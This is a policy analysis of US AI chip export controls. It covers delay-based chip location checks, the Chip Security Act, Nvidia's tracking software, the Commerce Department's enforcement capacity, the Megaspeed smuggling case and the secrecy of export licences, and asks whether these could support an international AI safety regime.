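Critics can say that a regime built on export controls would have no credibility abroad. A French or Indian developer would have to open its models to inspection to keep buying chips, while a larger American competitor bought the same chips with no conditions. Foreign governments would conclude that the safety rules existed to protect American companies. Lutnick's order gave them some grounds for this suspicion. Semafor reports that European and other allied officials were frustrated that their access to the models depended on decisions in Washington, and the first institutions to get Mythos 5 back were American.

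Defenders reply that duties on American developers should come from domestic law rather than export law. Every country regulates its own companies this way, and an exporting country can ask foreigners to meet a standard it already imposes at home. Nuclear power is a precedent. American reactors need licences from a domestic regulator, and foreign buyers of American reactor technology face separate export conditions. When West Germany, Japan and others complained that international inspections would handicap their nuclear industries, President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors. The offer answered the complaint without changing the scope of the export rules.

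The defenders are right not to stretch the 2018 Act to cover domestic training. Doing so would invite lawsuits, and accidents would still fall outside the Act's purposes. But their reply depends on a domestic standard that does not yet exist. The United States does not license models or their developers, so it would not qualify for the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose.

The November 2026 midterm elections improved the chances of a federal law, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will have at least 259 House seats, enough to pass a bill like Trahan's there without Republican votes. But the president has disclaimed mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto would take 290 House votes if every member voted.

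## Can checks on a chip's location serve both anti-smuggling and treaty verification?

In early December 2026, Congress was much closer to tracking American AI chips abroad than to regulating the companies that train models at home. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are after a sale, and its sponsors mainly want to stop smuggling to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the same checks could later help governments monitor an international AI agreement, and that export enforcement is a good place to test them. The argument is strong for location checks themselves, but a treaty would also have to cover chips that were never exported and establish what each large cluster was computing, and a chip's location reveals little about either.

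### How a chip can prove where it is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning works badly for checking a chip's location, because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead use delay-based location verification, which measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

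The check starts at a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer put in its hardware, and returns the signature, which the server can verify without knowing the key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. The server also times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

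maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the round trip is at most about 3,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses the slower figure, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer if the chip's owner might have a faster link than ordinary fibre.

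Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A reply after 20 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, so the chip could still be in China. A chip in Bangkok would have to answer a landmark in the same city in less than 10 milliseconds to show that it is outside China, because the border is less than 1,000 km away. A data centre in Hanoi, which is closer to the border, would have to answer a local landmark in about a millisecond.

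A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that cheating could therefore only widen the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. Alpay and Alpay point out that a long delay is not evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden country, because the owner can add delay. A long delay can also be innocent, because network traffic sometimes takes indirect routes. A regulator would therefore need repeated checks from several nearby landmarks, and a rule for handling chips that never reply quickly enough.

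Alpay and Alpay tested the timing part of the method on rented machines in 2026. Using 168 measuring points around the world, they placed one of Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 km of the data centre its operator had named, and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100 within 270 km. In another test with only 30 usable measuring points, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, too loose to tell Sofia, the machine's stated location, from Reykjavik. Precision depended mainly on how close the nearest measuring point was. The tests measured precision at declared sites, and a determined cheat would be harder to deal with.

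The method also depends on the reply coming from the right chip. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with the chip in a well-equipped laboratory might extract its key and use it to reply from elsewhere. They note that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, software that measured these differences identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

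That approach is a long way from use. The sample of 24 is small, and each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1 per cent (29 milliseconds) in running time would make the distance uncertain by more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the software must run at a consistent speed and that nobody must be able to speed it up.

Landmarks are cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used in their treaty draft, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

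Delay checks do not work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert it. Transformer describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. The warning sign is a chip that never checks in. To notice it, officials need a record of every chip sold and where it should be, and someone to visit the site.

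Inspections alone can miss smuggling. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working copies of servers already shipped to China. A remote check would probably have exposed the alleged scheme, because it requires a chip to sign a random number, which a dummy server cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald propose running remote checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They also suggest that BIS could pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy.

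### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a House version. A draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department one year, up from the original 180 days, to require location verification for AI chips before they are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

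Under the draft, exporters could use regular on-site audits instead of delay checks, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips abroad. The Commerce Department "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and may require licence holders to supply the information. The draft does not direct the department to require a tracking device in the hardware or a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

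The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By 11 November, the Senate had included the bill and two other chip-control measures in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put all three in the final package, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes.

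The package still had to pass both chambers, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. If the final text keeps the draft's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to write the requirement.

Nvidia acted on location checks before Congress did. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia released the software, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 as a free tool for monitoring chips in data centres. In early November it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast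 Asia*.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run the software. They will be able to use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia specified neither penalties for refusing nor a start date.

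Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips, including other makers' products, that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The requirement could raise this share quickly, but it does not apply to governments, universities or ordinary companies that run their own chips.

### The industry's objections

The announcement was a change for an industry that had argued against mandatory tracking for more than a year. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026, the association wrote that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology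 Review, reports that Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The trade groups also wanted proof that tracking works at a global scale before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers that nobody can produce that proof without first deploying the technology. That is a fair reply for country-level checks, especially now that Nvidia is making its own customers use them. But it does not address the point in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the 2025 bill did not specify what would happen if someone compromised the secure hardware the checks rely on.

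In October 2026, Nvidia also argued that the diversion authorities and reporters had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. But the amount found depends on how hard people look, and one purpose of better tracking is to find out how much smuggling they have missed.

The commercial objection is stronger. Trade groups quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say mandatory tracking would discourage exports and drive customers to Chinese competitors. Chinese chips still lag well behind Nvidia's, so few buyers will switch soon just to avoid tracking. The risk will grow if the gap narrows, and it also matters to a safety regime, because buyers who switch to Huawei chips leave the American tracking system.

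### What a treaty would need beyond location

In the table, "available" means that people already do the work, "near" means that it needs engineering but no new science, and "unproven" means that nobody has shown that it works against an owner who wants to cheat. The grades mostly follow Ansari's survey of hardware measures, Koopmanschap and Barten's paper on enforcement, and the 2026 tests of location checks.

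| What a treaty needs | What anti-smuggling work offers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The location of a declared chip | Delay checks and site visits | Near for delay checks; available for visits |
| A list of all new chips | Sales files, export records and possibly a BIS record | Near |
| Discovery of undeclared chips | Smuggling investigations | Available for very large sites in the open; unproven for small or hidden ones |
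| Coverage of chips in the United States | No legal duty | Available technically |
| Coverage of chips already sold | Software updates for recent Nvidia models | Near for those models; unproven for older and Chinese-made chips |
| Evidence of what a chip is running | Customer checks and some usage data | Available through inspectors; unproven for automatic checks |
| Data that rivals accept | Records held by an American company and agency | Unproven |

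A delay check can confirm where a registered chip is, but it cannot find one that nobody registered or connected. Epoch AI has not traced about 4.5 million advanced chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.1 million of them to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for more than 25 clusters, each able to finish a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days.

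New chips are much easier to list because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as training becomes more efficient. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and uses cooling equipment much like that on a shop or office.

The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act covers chips going to or changing hands in foreign countries, and Nvidia's requirement covers only foreign neoclouds. The obstacle to extending them to chips in the United States is legal and political. Reuters, citing two people who knew Google's operations, reported in 2025 that the company already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres for security. A treaty could use systems like Google's, but Congress would first have to make American companies share the results.

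**Chips already sold.** Under the draft, the duty would apply before a chip's next export or transfer, so an H100 that stayed with the same Malaysian owner for the same purpose would need no check. The Fleet Intelligence software could cover many of these chips, since it also runs on the H100's generation. But it adds cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

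Stronger protection would require new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure around the chip and a separate security processor that would destroy the chip if someone tried to extract its key. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that manufacturing the hardware and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. None of the American measures covers Huawei's chips. If a treaty also left out Huawei's chips, China could meet its obligations for imported chips while training AI on Chinese-made ones.

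A location check does not show what a chip is running, so a chip can be where its owner promised and still be part of a forbidden training run. Ansari reports that a classifier trained on data such as power use and network traffic distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model types. Fleet Intelligence already collects some similar data, including power use and how busy each chip is. But nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Recognising training also does not show how many operations a run has used, which is needed to check compliance with a treaty threshold.

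The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's software can access them. A treaty would need protected hardware to get a reliable count. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began in January 2027, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspectors until sometime between 2032 and 2035.

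Congress has shown little interest in checking what chips are doing. The 2025 draft lists "workload verification methods" among the subjects for the Commerce Department to study, but the numbering suggests that the drafters were deleting that item.

Under export controls, an American agency checks a foreign buyer with the help of an American manufacturer. A treaty would need evidence that both sides accept. Washington would worry that Chinese laboratories had extracted keys from chips in China, where the state could give them all the time and equipment they needed. Beijing would have as much reason to doubt an American company that vouched for chips in Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the two countries would check each other's enforcement at home.

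Ansari suggests borrowing a realistic standard from nuclear inspections, under which tampering with the equipment can be possible as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can follow up. That would suit a treaty better than export enforcement in one respect, because a treaty on very large training runs could tolerate the loss of a few dozen chips, while smuggling even that many breaks export law.

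A treaty body could take over the signed replies, landmark servers and inspection routines almost unchanged, because they work the same way whoever uses them. Using them for export enforcement is therefore useful preparation, as Avellar and Grunewald hope. Export enforcement will help much less with counting operations or finding undeclared clusters, and continuing it for longer will not make an American record credible to the Chinese government.

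### Who holds the data

Fleet Intelligence runs a program on the customer's server that reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Customers can then show the results to BIS. Tom's Hardware reported in early November that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data, and Nvidia has not explained how this will change for neoclouds. Nvidia both sells the chips and keeps the records, which is awkward, particularly as one of its customers, Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling.

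The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department collect the location and user of every covered chip abroad. Dorsey argues that the act protects privacy because companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, but that is true only of the basic reporting duty. A European or Malaysian cloud company might reasonably object to the department's collecting this information, because a foreign government could then see how much computing power each of the company's customers used, if the department counted those customers as users.

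Chinese authorities questioned in 2025 whether Nvidia's chips allowed hidden access, and Transformer suggests that the Chip Security Act had increased their concern. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that when Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software, it repeated that its chips had no remote off-switch and added that they had no built-in tracker. The software reads information from the chips without changing how they work.

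The Chinese complaint goes too far on the technical point. A delay check needs only a signature and a clock, and it reveals a chip's rough location without exposing the data on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a version that would reveal even less, in which the chip would work out its own position and prove only that it was inside a permitted area. Such a design might suit a treaty, because inspectors could confirm compliance without mapping a rival's data centres. It would still need better protection for the chip's key than current products offer.

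China's worry about what might come later is more reasonable. A government that can identify every chip and routinely contact it needs only one more step to make chips stop working unless they reply. Ansari warns that many states would reject a system in which one government could switch off their chips, and suggests requiring several governments to agree before any chip is switched off.

Foster has announced he will propose a stricter law in 2027. Each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting to other chips. This system resembles the licensing in the "Global Compute Pause Button" proposal, and would do far more for a safety regime than location checks can. If the US government alone issued the licences, Nvidia could no longer tell Chinese customers that nobody can turn off their chips from abroad.

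## Is the Commerce Department able and willing to run a safety regime?

Foster's proposal would require someone to issue operating licences for millions of chips. BIS is the obvious candidate, because it already decides which foreign buyers may have them. But its leaders tell Congress they cannot keep up with their current cases. BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, which helps American companies sell abroad. In November 2026, senators from both parties accused the department of moving too slowly against an important Nvidia customer.

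### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The administration had requested $68 million more in the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For fiscal year 2027, it has requested nearly twice what Congress gave for 2026.

| | Earlier | Latest | Sought for fiscal 2027 |
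|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | – | $235 million (2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (2025) | $122 million (2026) | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | – | 299 | 669 |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |
| Licence applications processed | nearly 38,000 (2023) | about 30,500 (2025) | – |
| Average processing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) | – |

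Most of the enforcement figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads have an obvious reason to claim a shortage of resources at a budget hearing, and outsiders have little evidence to check it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no long-term workforce planning at BIS since 2016. BIS officials blamed unpredictable budgets. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the current controls need, or how many a larger regime would need.

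Licensing has slowed, but people disagree about why. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed Lutnick and Kessler for the rise in average processing time from 38 days to 62, and pointed out that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. But the *Annual Report to Congress* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came before either man took office. BIS adds that 62 days is well within the legal benchmark of 90, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

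The average understates BIS's delays because it leaves out applications that officials have not yet decided, even if they have held one for a year. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, even for sales to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Part of the delay is built into the process. Other departments get 30 days to comment on an application that BIS refers to them, and disagreements go up through two committees, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

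Such waits would be expensive under a safety regime that required approval before training. The Texan company's 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and having to leave them idle for two months would tempt it to start training before applying for approval.

### What a safety regulator would have to watch

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after delivery. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers that June, which implies roughly 135 checks per officer for the year. At that pace, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year, but these would have to cover every kind of controlled good.

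Inspecting the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips one by one is impractical, but inspecting the sites that hold them is more manageable. If all the chips were in clusters of 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites, not many more than the number of checks BIS does in a year. With clusters of 750, there would be about 27,000 sites, and 65 officers who did nothing else would need three years to visit each once. The real number is probably closer to 2,000, since a few large sites hold most of the chips. However, many of these sites are in the United States, where BIS has no export licence to enforce.

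The new licences and monthly reports under the November 2026 rule will take up much of any new capacity. Yet the 2027 request contains nothing for the licence backlog, as Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out.

Safety evaluation needs different staff from chip enforcement. An officer with modest training can count servers, but judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes machine-learning researchers, biologists and access to the model. BIS has asked for 38 engineers and technical experts, but they would assess goods for licensing and support prosecutions. In the same budget, it asked for 40 analysts to work on tariffs, which it also administers. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal to give the bureau technical advisory committees, which could bring in some outside knowledge.

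The department has staff at CAISI who test models, but they cannot refuse a licence. If Belfield is right about how rarely companies train at the frontier, the department would have perhaps only a few dozen evaluations to do each year, compared with 30,500 export applications. It would need to recruit scarce specialists more than to expand its licensing staff.

BIS's penalties also suit export violations better than safety violations. Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. An unsafe training run in Texas involves no sale, so if Congress extended the present formula to cover it, the fine would probably stop at about $374,000, less than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

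Officials' argument for more money also favors other work over safety. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). By Peters's figures, an enforcement budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But an agency that defends its budget this way has a reason to prefer cases that end in large penalties, and checking that a developer tested its model properly will seldom lead to one.

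### Paying insiders for tips

Congress may give BIS more information without more staff. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

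In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking tools, $252 million for selling equipment to a listed company. Under the bill, a whistleblower whose original information had led to that fine could have collected a reward of between $25 million and $76 million.

Insiders would be just as useful to a safety regime, because a developer's engineers know what a cluster is computing and whether a safety test was conducted honestly. But the bill rewards reports of export violations, so an engineer who revealed that her employer had hidden a dangerous test result would get nothing from the fund unless the company had also broken export law. The bill provides no new money, since fines would pay for both the rewards and running the programme. Investigators, who by Kessler's account already have too many leads, would have to meet the bill's 60-day deadline.

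### The H200 decision

The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration promotes American exports, partly through commercial officers abroad. The department also runs the American AI Exports Program, which it opened in March 2026 to help companies export packages of AI technology. But the 2027 budget proposal would cut trade promotion while nearly doubling BIS's budget, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade enforcement gets funding boost in president's proposed budget*.

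The clearest conflict between promoting chip sales and controlling them came from the White House. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. President Trump announced on social media that he had told President Xi Jinping of the decision. On 13 January 2026 BIS put the decision into its rule on case-by-case review, with the conditions on testing, American supply and remote users. The next day Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States before going to customers elsewhere, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports. The tariff gave the government a way to collect its share of each sale.

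BIS had counted a restriction on Nvidia's H20, a much weaker chip than the H200, among its achievements of 2025. Trump made the H200 decision himself, so it does not prove that Commerce officials put sales ahead of security. But it does show that once the president wants a sale, BIS will write terms for it even if it had presumed it would refuse. The government also earns money from the tariff only when it approves a sale.

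The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, according to Lau and colleagues. Licensing records released that month show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, describes Kessler's July hearing as the first official confirmation that H200s had begun to ship. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

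### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments described the early history of the case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's report on the statement, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

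The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the handover followed in late 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* mentions reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch. A Commerce spokesman replied that the department had followed proper procedure.

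That defence is a reasonable explanation for the hand-over, since prosecutors, not BIS, bring criminal charges. It is a weaker explanation for why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. BIS can list a company while a criminal inquiry continues, and a listing would not have tipped off Megaspeed, because BIS agents had already interviewed its chief executive.

The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. China calls the accusation groundless. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, but Commerce "had the pen" (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade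 ban*).

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the list, its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same day, after Trump pressed Nvidia's directors, the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that one of the listed companies was a Singapore unit of the Chinese group Alibaba, which denied diverting chips.

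Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had listed Megaspeed without a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. BIS rejected his reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the worldwide foreign direct product rule covers advanced AI chips anyway, so the omission probably matters little for Nvidia's best products.

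House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Trump backed Lutnick and said the secretary may have delayed the listing to avoid a confrontation with China. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks, and BIS had stopped adding anyone to a list that had grown by 465 entries in 2023. Such a broad freeze looks more like an effort to avoid conflict with China than a favour to Nvidia, but that would not explain why Commerce paused its investigation, if it did.

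Suspending penalties for diplomatic reasons would by itself weaken a safety regime. If the department suspends penalties whenever relations with Beijing are delicate, a developer in India or France cannot assume that a Chinese competitor will face the same rules.

### A rule that BIS said it did not write

When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS still published it in Kessler's name, because the Commerce Department holds the power to change the EAR. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called the bureau's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented, according to *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, a UA.News summary of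 a South China Morning Post report.

BIS must now enforce a policy that it has publicly disowned. Exporters will ask it about the unclear passages, and its lawyers will probably have to help defend the rule if a data centre sues. Its licensing officers review applications case by case, so they could approve most of them or refuse most of them without any change to the rule.

Rhodium Group treats the episode as Bessent taking over Commerce policy. If so, Commerce's reluctance would not block a safety regime, because a president who wanted one could have another department draft it and order BIS to publish it. But a president can just as easily push Commerce the other way, as Trump did over the H200.

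### Can one department sell chips and police them?

Critics argue that the Commerce Department's two roles, promoting exports and controlling them, undermine each other. Officials who count foreign sales as successes will come to see a refused licence as a failure, and they can present a commercial concession as a security measure. Foreign customers who see Washington use licences to bargain will also doubt that their supply is secure. Congress accepted a similar argument about nuclear power in 1974, when it split the agency that both promoted and regulated reactors.

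The Gulf deals show how hard it can be to tell the two jobs apart. BIS counts its part in technology agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as an achievement, and says the agreements allow chip sales under "strong security conditions". Warren objects that BIS later gave G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence despite reported concerns about diversion to China. An official who had negotiated the investment would find it awkward to investigate her complaint.

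Defenders of a combined department reply that an agency close to industry learns more and has something to offer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list within a month of Commerce's request for records, 17 months before BIS listed the company. A regulator without licences to grant would have had to rely on fines or prove its case first. Commerce could also offer chips in return for safety tests, as it has offered them to the Emirates for security terms.

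That reply describes a better-run agency than BIS has recently been. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it stresses enforcement. *More Guards, No Guides* cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 per cent of the companies surveyed thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines, against 47 per cent for the other export control agencies. The council's members want faster licences, so they are not neutral, but offering access in exchange for compliance works only if companies believe they will get it.

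Slow licensing has also held up the AI exports that Trump wants to promote, so ordinary exporters have gained little from having the same department promote and regulate their exports. Jensen Huang, who could lobby the president directly, did much better.

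## Can secret licensing decisions support a regime that others must trust?

A company cannot look up its competitors' licences to see whether BIS treats them the same way, because the 2018 Act keeps those licences secret. Export controls can work like this because BIS answers only to the American government. A safety regime would ask other countries to accept limits on their own developers, and they would want evidence that everyone else was keeping to the same limits.

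### What BIS may not publish

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold from the public almost everything it receives or produces in handling a licence, including the application, the decision and the information behind it. The rule also covers evidence from investigations. This material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Commerce Secretary may release it only after deciding that publication is in the national interest.

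The same protection covers information that BIS obtains or supplies under an international agreement. If BIS used the Act to collect data on chips for a treaty, it would normally have to keep that data from the public.

The rule exists partly to protect trade secrets. An order for 75,000 chips shows competitors how fast a company plans to grow, and exporters would tell BIS as little as possible if rivals could read their files. It protects intelligence sources too, because a published explanation of why BIS distrusts a buyer might expose the person who informed on it. Corporate buyers and individuals named in the paperwork also have an interest in privacy.

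Outsiders also cannot use shipping records to check how many of the chips that BIS approves for export leave the country. Exporters file electronic declarations of what they send abroad, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* reserves these for official use.

Congress has much better access. The chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls can demand any licensing file. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) shows that one of its senior members asked for licence data every three months. A newer law requires the Commerce Department to send two committees a yearly report on licences involving organisations on the Entity List. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already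 have requested everything in the report.

Members may not publish confidential files, however, unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. After the president allowed H200 sales to China, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the two committees, used the Act to demand the licensing files, according to Meeks's office. As members of the minority, they could read such files but could not make them public without Republican votes.

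### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. They covered December 2025 to 11 May 2026. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about one in four. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May.

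In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur lists some of the largest approvals. Tencent and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, could each buy about 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy almost 100,000 and Alibaba 75,000. BIS also approved 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

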